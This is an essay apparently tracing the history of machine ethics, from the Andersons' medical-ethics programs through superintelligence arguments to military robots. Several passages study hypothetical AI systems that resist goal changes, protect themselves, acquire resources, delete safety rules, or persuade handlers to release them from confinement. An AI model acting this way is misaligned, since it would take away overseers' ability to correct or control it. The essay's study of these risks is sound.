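Allen gave a better example in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), an essay for The New York Times. An engineer could fit a car with a breathalyser that stops it from starting if the driver has drunk too much. Wallach and Allen called this operational morality, because the engineer has made the moral decision in advance. But the device can't distinguish a driver who just wants to get home from one who had two drinks with dinner and has a sick four-year-old in the back seat. A car with what they called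 functional morality could take that into account. It might estimate the risk of an accident from traffic data, let the driver override the lock and record who had taken responsibility. Allen thought engineers could build such systems with existing technology or technology expected within five to ten years.

### The Andersons' three reasons

The Andersons set out their own case most fully in a 2007 article. They began with the harm that machines could already do or might soon do, and cited three projects. South Korea had brought together more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put "a robot in every home by 2010". A vehicle had driven itself across 132 miles of desert in a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, which was planning another in an urban setting. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme was developing armed robotic vehicles.

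These projects had mixed results. South Korea did not come close to having a robot in every home by 2010. Six vehicles finished the urban competition in November 2007. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's programme in 2009. Allen's expectations for cars were more accurate. In 2011 Google's self-driving cars needed a human to intervene about once every 1,000 miles, and he thought a responsible person would have to supervise such cars for another five to ten years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

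The founders relied on forecasts, but mostly about particular products over a few years. A wrong forecast of when household robots would arrive weakens the claim that the work was urgent, but it has little effect on the rest of the argument, because reminder systems for patients and automated credit checks were already in use.

The Andersons' next reason was public fear. They thought people were afraid of autonomous intelligent machines because they didn't know whether the machines would behave ethically. They also thought society might stop AI research if researchers couldn't build in safeguards. Weld and Etzioni had said something similar in 1994. The Andersons mentioned the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), in which the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up dangerous technologies. They offered machine ethics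 as a more realistic solution.

Highly intelligent AI enters the argument indirectly. If the public fears such machines, AI researchers have a reason to work on ethics even if they think the fears are premature. But the aim would partly be to reassure people, and the programs the Andersons had built could not show whether the research would also make very intelligent machines safe.

Their remaining reason was that the work could improve ethical theory. Philosophers often discuss artificial examples and leave their principles vague, whereas a programmer has to specify everything. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes Philosophy honest". In 2011, Allen thought that designing artificial moral agents could even revolutionise moral philosophy. This reason doesn't depend on any forecast, so it would hold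 even if robots were never sold.

### What the founders expected of AI

In 2011, Allen was sceptical mainly of the singularity, which Kurzweil had forecast for 2045. He thought its supporters assumed too much, in particular that intelligence is fundamentally computation. In his view, research on the brain and on how bodies interact with their surroundings had shown that programs that manipulate abstract symbols were inadequate. He described fully human-level moral agency as science fiction "for now". He added that "friendly A.I.", the project of making a superhuman machine benevolent, would need considerable scientific progress.

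Allen was less sceptical about the long run. In the interview, he said that he was somewhat more pessimistic than people who predicted a rapid take-off within 25 to 30 years, but that he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can, physically or cognitively. But he didn't think the case for machine ethics depended on such robots, because the military was already paying for research on whether autonomous robots could follow the laws of war.

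The Andersons' reasons are harder to determine. In their 2007 article, they anticipated fully autonomous robots that would "challenge our notions of the very nature of intelligence", but their research was about reminding patients to take medicine. Michael Anderson explained in 2021 that most people regarded machine ethics as science fiction when the Andersons started, so they "purposefully limited the scope" of their research to immediate, practical concerns, hoping to convince scientists that it was needed. He added that if superintelligence arrives and people have given little thought to how it should behave towards them, they will probably have little say in the matter.

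This is a good reason not to take the founding papers entirely at face value. Authors who want to convince sceptical colleagues will write about reminder systems rather than superintelligence, whatever first interested them. But Anderson said this 17 years after the first paper, when superintelligence was a much more respectable subject, and he did not say that it had been their real motive. His recollection is probably best read as evidence that they had both concerns and published only one of them.

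A few people in or near the field discussed superhuman machines openly from the start. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* for a machine ethics symposium, apparently the one in 2005. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. In the 2011 collection, J. Storrs Hall predicted that computers would eventually do anything a human can and might become more intelligent than people. According to Anderson and Anderson, he concluded that people would be wise to have taught such machines their responsibilities by then. The editors put his article alongside Moor's in the book's opening section, on the nature of machine ethics.

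### A program that added up pleasure

The first programs were very simple. The Andersons and Armen began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham had described this as a kind of arithmetic, so it was an obvious theory to program. For each possible action, the program asks who would be affected and how. It then calculates:

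Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

Intensity runs from −2 for great displeasure to +2 for great pleasure. Duration might be measured in days, and probability is the chance that the person will feel the pleasure or displeasure.

Suppose a care robot can run a noisy massage machine at night for a patient in pain, or wait until morning. Another patient is asleep in the same room. With made-up numbers, the sum looks like this:

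| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massage now | Patient in pain | +2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.80 |
| Massage now | Sleeper | −1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| Wait | Patient in pain | −1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| Wait | Sleeper | +1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.45 |

The massage scores 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 and waiting scores 0, so the robot should start the massage. If a second sleeper with the same numbers shares the room, the massage's score falls to −0.10 and the score for waiting rises to 0.45, so the robot should wait and leave the patient in pain.

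The Andersons thought a machine might follow this theory better than people do, because it wouldn't make arithmetic mistakes or favour its friends, and it could consider more possible actions. The difficulty is getting the numbers. They regarded that as a problem for AI in general, separate from the ethical calculation, but the result of that calculation depends entirely on the numbers.

They also had doubts about the theory itself. It can justify sacrificing one person for the benefit of others, as the second sleeper shows, and it leaves out what people deserve for their past actions. The Andersons therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, which normally bind but can be overridden by a stronger duty. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and the Andersons wanted a program to find one.

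### A program that learned which duty should win

They chose a narrow problem in medical ethics. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to avoid harming the patient, to do the patient good and to respect the patient's autonomy, here meaning the right to decide for oneself.

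The program, MedEthEx, used inductive logic programming, a method that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. With illustrative scores, it works as follows:

1. A person scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicine. Trying again scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +1.
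2. The program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again, which gives +4, +4 and −2.
3. Ethicists agree that the worker should try again, so these differences are an example of the first action being better. Reversing the two actions gives −4, −4 and +2, an example of the first action being worse.
4. The program starts with the rule that any action is better than any other. This is right about the first example and wrong about the reversed one, so the program adds a condition. Requiring a difference of at least +1 on avoiding harm is enough to separate them.
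5. Now suppose another patient refuses the same drug after careful thought, so that accepting scores +2 on autonomy and trying again scores −2. The differences for trying again are +4, +4 and −4. Ethicists say that the worker should accept this refusal, but the rule favours trying again. The program therefore also requires a difference of at least −2 on autonomy. To cover the case for accepting, it adds an alternative: an action is better if its advantage on autonomy is at least +3.

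The program continues until its rule fits every example it has seen. The Andersons trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 possible cases in their version of the dilemma, and the resulting principle gave the answer that ethicists agreed on in the other 14. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or seriously fail to benefit the patient.

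The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments. The result is neat but small. The correct answers came from a discussion of similar cases in a single book, and the Andersons assumed that other ethicists would agree with them. People also made many of the moral judgments themselves when they decided which duties mattered and how to score a patient's situation. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) criticised the reliance on intuitions, which can conflict. They proposed deriving principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons for acting be coherent.

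The Andersons then used the same principle in EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take their medicine. For each dose, a doctor enters when it is due, how much harm and lost benefit could result from missing it, and how many hours each would take. As time passes, the scores for not reminding the patient get worse. EthEl issues a reminder when the principle favours one, and if the patient keeps refusing, it eventually notifies the doctor. EthEl acted on its own conclusions, whereas MedEthEx only gave advice. By 2010 the Andersons had put an ethical principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that Scientific American (2010) described as the first robot to have one.

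Other early programs were just as limited. Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO retrieved past cases relevant to a dilemma in engineering ethics, but did worse than an ethics review board at the same task. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed searching the web for common opinions about an action, reasoning that a household robot would be safer if it imitated millions of people rather than a few ethicists.

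### What philosophers and computer scientists wanted from each other

The Andersons wanted philosophers to state their theories precisely enough to program and to concentrate on the situations in which machines would operate. They wanted AI researchers to admit that they were naive about ethics and to let ethicists decide when a machine's behaviour raised a moral question. The Andersons thought it unwise to build autonomous machines at all where ethicists disagreed about the right behaviour.

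Allen and colleagues thought engineers might treat ethics as one more set of constraints, such as obeying speed limits, while philosophers would want to program a whole ethical theory. Wallach and Allen called the second approach top-down and contrasted it with bottom-up methods, in which a machine learns from examples or from trial and error. They favoured a hybrid in which learned responses would be quick and sensitive to context, and the machine would then check the results against principles and retrain itself if necessary. Allen admitted that this last part might really be science fiction.

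Engineers and philosophers found it difficult to cooperate. Allen said that engineers prefer well-defined problems, while philosophers are drawn to hard cases because they reveal how theories differ. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, he conceded that philosophers tend to qualify everything and rarely give clear advice. He also thought that many computer scientists misunderstood what moral philosophers were trying to do. In his 2011 essay, he warned that engineers would wait a long time for philosophers to produce a theory they could implement, and that philosophers would probably dislike the result if they left the job to engineers.

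Some readers doubted that either group would have much influence. In the online discussion of Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, a commenter who claimed over thirty years' experience running an engineering department predicted that company lawyers and public relations consultants would make all the decisions. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to the goal itself, arguing that wise people don't decide what to do by following principles, and that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that followed them properly. He thought that neural networks might instead learn from past cases under guidance, much as children do. Engineers might then be able to copy that skill from one machine to another, whereas each person has to learn it afresh.

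## What did people who expected superintelligence want from machine morality?

Other writers came to machine morality by asking what would happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. They wanted to give a superintelligent machine good goals before it became too powerful to stop, and to make sure it kept them. They had little interest in how a medication reminder program should treat a patient who refuses a dose.

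This work began at almost the same time as the founders' work. J. Storrs Hall's essay on the subject dates from 2000 and cites the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser, which had not yet come out.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea behind most of this work came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had expected an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that humanity's survival depended on building one early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. Its machines could design still better ones, soon leaving people far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell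 us how to keep it under control". Later writers worried mostly about that condition.

Good's reasoning doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each new machine needs half as long as the one before. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … years, stays below four years however many generations there are. But if improvements become harder to find and each generation takes 20% longer than the last, ten generations take about 52 years. People who disagree about whether an explosion would happen largely disagree about which of these patterns is more realistic.

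### Good goals instead of a list of rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), wrote the first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He required a "Friendly AI" to keep benefiting people even after improving itself far beyond the human level. This ruled out solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they would stop working as the AI improved.

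Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems:

- Content: getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly.
- Acquisition: making it able to learn what is right.
- Structure: making it want to learn what is right.

He considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI. Programmers will almost certainly make mistakes about content, and an AI that wants to get things right can help correct them, while one that only follows a long list of prohibitions can't. The Andersons' MedEthEx addressed content and, to a small extent, acquisition. It had no wants, but that didn't matter in a program that only gave advice.

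Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, wanted machines to have a conscience, and remarked that there had been almost no research in machine ethics. He thought special instructions to protect humans would fail once machines were smarter than people, because the machines would find the loopholes. He proposed a universal ethics that machines would find as valuable as people do, since the machines would probably want to build smarter machines themselves. He wrote that building "superhuman sociopaths" would be "blatantly stupid". He also thought that if people could create machines morally better than themselves, they had a duty to do so.

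The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly distinguished the ethics of superintelligence from the ethics of existing machines. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that a superintelligence should have friendliness as its top goal, and that all humans, and probably many animals, should get a significant share of its benefits. One danger he saw was that its developers would make it serve only themselves.

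In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) addressed people in machine ethics. They accepted that the field's usual simplifying assumptions suited the near future, but warned that they might not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

### The argument, premise by premise

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument. With some steps from Bostrom and others, it runs as follows:

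1. A more capable machine achieves its goals more fully. This is close to a definition, because Muehlhauser and Helm use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer" because people associate intelligence with unrelated virtues such as honesty.
2. Intelligence does not by itself supply good goals. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips, but would give it no reason to stop.
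3. A slightly wrong goal, pursued with great power, does great harm. The paperclip machine doesn't hate anyone. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories because that produces more paperclips.
4. Correction may be impossible later. A machine that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to resist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal-driven system would try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions, because both help with almost any goal.
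5. So people have to settle the machine's morality before they switch it on.

Bostrom also found the reasoning in premise 4 reassuring. A machine that wants to help people will not turn itself into one that doesn't, so getting the goal right once could be enough. But he noted that this reasoning applies to a machine with a clearly identified top goal. People have competing desires and may have no top goal, and a machine that acquires its behaviour from examples might be similar.

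Premise 3 depends on how the machine interprets its instructions. Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom saw that a superintelligence could probably work out what people meant. Yudkowsky discussed a story in which an AI asked to solve a mathematical problem converts the whole solar system into computers, killing everyone. He pointed out that the story is frightening only because the audience can tell that this is unfriendly. An AI that fully grasped everything the audience understands might need no crude safeguards. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to determine the real intention behind a request. Making the machine care about what people meant is therefore harder than making it understand them, and that care has to be part of its goals from the start.

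### A plausible theory with a terrible result

Muehlhauser and Helm tested moral theories with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them throughout the universe forever, exactly as stated. They call the genie a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told.

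One of their cases uses the theory that the right action is the one that best satisfies people's desires. This sounds reasonable, since it lets people decide for themselves what is good for them. Suppose a machine scores each option by the share of human desires that it would satisfy. The percentages here are invented:

| Option | Power needed | Desires satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | None | 40% |
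| Build better housing and hospitals | Ordinary | 55% |
| Build a worldwide utopia | Enormous | 90% |
| Rewire every brain to want only to lie on the ground | Enormous | 100% |

A machine with ordinary power builds the hospitals, so its owners conclude that they gave it a good moral theory. If the same machine had enough power to carry out any option in the table, it would rewire everyone instead.

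Utopia scores less than 100% on satisfying desires because some desires conflict, as when two people each want to win the same election. One person's preferences can also be inconsistent, so that no possible world satisfies them all. Replacing everybody's desires with one that is easy to satisfy solves both problems. A machine that did this would be applying the theory correctly, so better calculation would not prevent it.

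Other moral theories lead to similar problems. A machine that maximised pleasure, like the Andersons' first program, might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds repeating one maximally pleasant experience. A machine that minimised suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that if designers added a rule against changing people's desires or killing them, but kept it separate from the machine's goals, a superoptimizer would treat the rule as an obstacle and might delete it or build another machine without it. A rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", requires an exact definition of harm, which leads back to the original problem.

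They also rejected learning from examples, the method of McLaren, Guarini, and Rzepka and Araki. They argued that a very powerful machine would create situations unlike any in its training, and that it might have learned the wrong principle anyway. They repeated a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest but had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment, but neural networks do make this kind of mistake.

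The thought experiment shows less than it might seem to. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they hadn't covered every theory, and they left out Ross's prima facie duties, which the Andersons used. They also chose an agent that applies one theory completely literally, without checking whether anyone likes the results. Still, the thought experiment is a fair warning against judging a moral theory by how well it works in a weak machine.

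Their own proposal was to use the values people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky had suggested a version of this in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". One reason for it is that people are poor judges of what they want now. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two photographed women was more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

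Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim to have a working method. They did not know whose values to extrapolate, whether different people's values would converge, or whether any computer could do the calculation. The Andersons had asked moral philosophers for clear principles covering a few situations, but Muehlhauser and Helm needed a procedure that would still be safe when applied to everything.

### Where the forecast date matters

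None of the five premises specifies when superintelligence will arrive. If it is 200 years away, people will still have to settle its morality before it arrives, though they have less reason to begin now.

The expected arrival date of superintelligence affects when moral research should start. Suppose the research takes 30 years, and a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2070. Researchers who start in 2040 would have an even chance of finishing in time, but for a 90% chance they would have had to start in 2010. Someone who accepts the argument should pay more attention to the early end of a forecast than to its median.

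Bostrom wrote that several authors saw a substantial chance of superintelligence within a few decades, citing Kurzweil, Moravec and his own earlier work. But he relied on the weaker claim that there was no good reason to think the chance was negligible that it would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. He thought even a small chance of its arriving soon deserved serious attention because so much was at stake. Muehlhauser and Helm spoke only of "sometime in the next century".

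Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an AI controlling traffic might endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence might endanger everyone. With about six billion people alive in 2001, a 0.1% chance of losing them all equals an expected loss of six million. He didn't think people should decide by arithmetic alone, but he thought the calculation supported preparing for superintelligence, the less likely case.

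He also argued from the growth of computing power. In 2001 a single chip performed around a billion operations per second, and that figure doubled about every two years. More computing power makes it easier to create AI by crude methods, but doesn't obviously make it easier to create Friendly AI. Each year of delay would therefore lower the skill needed to build a dangerous machine without much changing the skill needed to build a safe one.

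These writers clearly took up machine morality because they expected superintelligence, or at least took the possibility seriously, so the common explanation of the field's growth fits them much better than it fits Allen or the Andersons. But it fits them only loosely, because most of their arguments would still hold if superintelligence were delayed by several decades.

### What if there is no explosion?

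Like Allen, the economist Robin Hanson doubted a rapid take-off. He and Yudkowsky debated it at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across many projects, so that no single machine would suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one self-improving machine might.

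If Hanson is right, premise 4 becomes much weaker. People would have time to notice a machine's bad goals and correct them, and other machines of similar ability could help restrain it. Designers could then learn from their mistakes, as engineers usually do.

Yudkowsky argued that a cautious forecaster and a cautious engineer should make different assumptions. Someone predicting a toll bridge's income should assume that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in heavy lorries. Likewise, he thought a designer of Friendly AI should prepare for a take-off lasting weeks or hours, although he also considered a very fast take-off the most likely outcome. His argument is good if the precaution takes little effort, and he expected friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming work. It is less convincing if preparing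 for a sudden take-off means neglecting the problems of a gradual one.

A gradual take-off could also end badly. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, warned that people might hand over more and more decisions to machines because machines decided better, until society could no longer function without them. Correction would then be impossible in practice, even if nobody had lost a sudden contest with a superintelligence.

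### Would a superintelligence discover morality by itself?

Some people think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what is right. Among the writers who expected superintelligence, Hall was the most sympathetic to this idea. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he suggested that people had become morally better by becoming smarter, and that AI would develop a "hyperhuman morality". As partial evidence, he noted that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes.

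Muehlhauser and Helm replied that the link between IQ and crime may depend on human brains and human societies, so it is weak evidence about machines. Bostrom's position suggests a further reply. He agreed that a superintelligence could answer moral questions better than people, to the extent that reasoning can answer them, but he still thought its designers had to choose its motives. A machine built to make paperclips could know everything about ethics and use that knowledge only to predict how people would react.

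This reply assumes that someone can fully understand a moral truth without being moved by it, which many philosophers deny, at least for rational agents. But trusting a superintelligence to be good means assuming both that there are moral truths of the right kind and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would act on them, which is a lot to assume when mistakes may be permanent.

Hall thought machines would eventually evolve consciences on their own, but only after many machine societies had risen and collapsed, and he didn't want to wait for that. In a later article for the Foresight Institute, he described conscience as a separate module in the human mind and called the Singularity Institute's approach to machine morality completely unworkable.

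Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raised the opposite worry, that a machine with good values might reason its way out of them. In an interview with Muehlhauser for MIRI, he compared friendliness to religious belief. Many people learn as children that serving God is their highest purpose, then give this up as adults. Muehlhauser, a former Christian who had done this himself, answered that humans aren't built around a fixed set of goals, but a machine could be, and such a machine would have no reason to regard its concern for people as an error. But he admitted that even rational agents sometimes change their ultimate goals, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent this.

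### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

Yampolskiy thought machine ethics was the wrong approach. He complained that most papers in the field were purely philosophical arguments about which moral code to install, although no code could satisfy everyone. He would not be satisfied with a machine that passed Allen's moral Turing test, either. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and in the interview he compared designing them to designing any other product, where the manufacturer should ask whether the system strictly follows its specification. For example, a military drone could find possible targets, but a person would decide whether to fire.

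One of his proposals was to confine a superintelligence and ask it only "safe questions", which people could answer without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each equally likely to be the one that works, and testing either takes three years. If the scientist chooses at random, finding the cure takes three or six years, or 4.5 on average. If the machine correctly identifies which to test first, it takes three. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer does no more harm than an unlucky random choice.

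The protocol is ingenious, but a superintelligence would be valuable mostly for answering questions that people can't. Its owners would be under constant pressure to ask for more. Bostrom had also warned that a confined superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it, even if it could communicate only by text.

Yampolskiy quoted Hanson to support relying on law instead of shared values. Hanson suggested that when machines are far more capable than people, choosing them will be like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees needn't share their neighbours' values as long as the neighbours respect their property. The comparison is helpful for machines that still need the law themselves, but it is less clear why machines that could easily change the law would keep the parts that protect people.

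Muehlhauser saw the two approaches as complementary. He thought safety engineering might be enough for limited systems, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy largely agreed about the limits of his own method. He said that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them, but he expected that someone would. He thought confinement and safety engineering would "at best" delay the problem.

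The disagreement was smaller than Yampolskiy's title, *Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, suggests. He made a good case against relying on a machine's moral judgment while people can still supervise it. He offered no alternative for the situation that worried Muehlhauser and Helm because he thought there was none.

### The book, the open letter and the money

For more than a decade, few people outside a small circle paid attention to this work, until Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. It developed the argument of his 2003 paper at much greater length. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book, and Vice described Bostrom as "riding a new wave of notoriety".

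In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico. An open letter on beneficial AI and a $10 million donation from Musk for research followed, according to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but gave no date for human-level AI. An attached list of research priorities also covered nearer problems, including how a driverless car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. People could therefore sign the letter without expecting superintelligence soon or ever.

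About 300 teams applied for grants. FLI chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and most of the rest came from Musk's donation. FLI kept about $4 million for later work (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*).

How much of the $7 million went to moral questions depends on what counts as a moral question. A Duke University project on building ethics into AI and an Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI research were clearly about ethics. Together they received roughly $220,000 over two years. A third year at the same rate would bring this to about $330,000, just under 5% of the total. Only the Duke project was machine ethics in the strict sense, since the Oxford code was for researchers.

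Other projects dealt with ethics less directly. The largest grant, $1.5 million or about 21% of the total, went to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's purpose as policy and technical research. A study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" got $136,000, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentions attempts to teach AI to infer people's preferences from their body language.

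If learning human preferences counts as a moral question, the share is well above 5%. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser would probably have counted it, because they thought a safe superintelligence would have to learn what people value. But a researcher can study preferences without asking which of them are good, and much of the new money supported technical work of that kind. Some of the money went to forecasting. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310, which would help fund one part-time researcher for another year.

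## How did cars, weapons and care robots bring in new disciplines?

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about superintelligence, engineers, lawyers, psychologists and social scientists began studying machine morality because of machines that weren't very intelligent. These were mostly cars, weapons and care robots that could act for a while without human direction, or that people expected to do so within a few years.

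DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. None of the 15 vehicles that started finished the course of about 140 miles, and the best covered just over 7. Five vehicles finished the second race, in October 2005. DARPA wanted the technology for the armed forces because Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won the second race, went on to start Google's driverless car project, so the same engineering soon raised moral questions about ordinary traffic as well as war.

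### Armed robots and the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether software could keep an armed robot within the laws of war. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. He told Communications of the ACM that the grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, but that nobody had laughed when he brought up robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting.

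Arkin thought robots might eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire even if this means its own destruction. His design added an "ethical governor" to a robot's normal software:

1. The normal software proposes an attack.
2. The governor checks whether a person has given the robot an obligation to engage that target.
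3. It then checks for prohibitions, such as a protected building too close to the target. A single prohibition stops the attack.
4. If the robot refuses, another program tells the operator why. Two people have to sign before the robot can fire anyway, and military lawyers receive a report.

The operator can also stop an attack that the governor has allowed.

In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, Arkin said there was no way to give robots human moral reasoning any time soon. He recommended using them in narrow situations, such as clearing rooms or protecting a perimeter, where roboticists can define the right actions in advance. He also thought nobody should build robot armies, partly because people need to be on the battlefield to understand how horrible war is.

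Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that a robot could apply the laws of war at all. In "The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare" (2012), he pointed out that these laws define a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features for the robot to detect. A commander must also judge whether the military advantage of an attack justifies the civilian deaths it may cause, and there is no agreed way to measure one against the other. Arkin answered that soldiers often get these judgments wrong too, so a robot would only have to do better than they do.

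In "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing someone lawfully requires a person to consider whether that death is justified. He compared this to a trial, which a machine could not provide even if it always reached the right verdict, because no person would have judged the case. Better technology can't remove this objection, so if Asaro is right, forecasts about AI hardly matter to the morality of autonomous weapons. Sharkey's objection, by contrast, becomes weaker as machines get better at recognising people and situations.

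Lawyers asked who would be responsible for an unlawful killing by a robot. The founders of machine ethics had mostly asked what a machine should do, which is less help in deciding who is responsible after it does something wrong. In "Losing Humanity" (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found problems with holding any of them responsible. For example, the commander might not have been able to foresee the attack, and punishing a robot achieves nothing. Arkin's two signatures partly solve this, but they are required only for attacks that the robot has refused to make, not for those that the governor wrongly allows.

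Sharkey and Asaro helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and in 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

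### The Navy's $7.5 million

In May 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced a five-year, $7.5 million grant for research on whether machines could learn to choose right from wrong, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. That was $1.5 million a year, fifteen times what Arkin had received. It was also slightly more than the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on all its projects the following year.

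Tufts University led the work with Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and consultants came from Georgetown and Yale. According to *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), the team included experts in theories of moral thinking, experiments on human reasoning, formal logic, software design and robotics. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, was the principal investigator. Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer worked on logic, and the psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people make moral judgments.

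Paul Bello, who directed the Navy office's cognitive science programme, told Defense One that unmanned systems were still "dumb" compared with people but were becoming automated faster than before. International Business Times repeated his remark but described the project's aim as a robot with humanlike consciousness. The project's own account, Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, doesn't mention building consciousness. Bello's reason for the project was that he expected fairly stupid machines to become more autonomous.

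The researchers called their goal "moral competence". Malle explained to Brown University (2014) that this involves more than doing the right thing. A morally competent person also:

- knows the norms of the community they live in;
- uses those norms to guide their own behaviour;
- notices when other people break them;
- has the vocabulary to justify an action or apologise for it.

The Andersons' MedEthEx, which recommended whether to challenge a patient's refusal, could do some of the second and almost none of the rest. Malle didn't think a single "moral module" could do all four, because people use many processes to do them, including perception, learning and communication.

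The team planned a system with several levels. The fastest would only flag that a situation was ethically charged, the next would combine deduction with analogy, and the slower ones would use increasingly powerful logics. The robot would also have to explain its reasoning in English. Malle gave the example of a medical robot whose cancer patient begs for more morphine when the supervising doctor can't be reached. He thought it would be unethical to build robots with such duties and leave them amoral. Danielson's objection to Wallach and Allen applies here too, since a hospital could make sure a doctor is always reachable. But having a doctor available doesn't help much with Malle's rescue robot, which hears a child and an older adult crying under the rubble after an earthquake and has to go to one of them first.

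### Whom do people blame?

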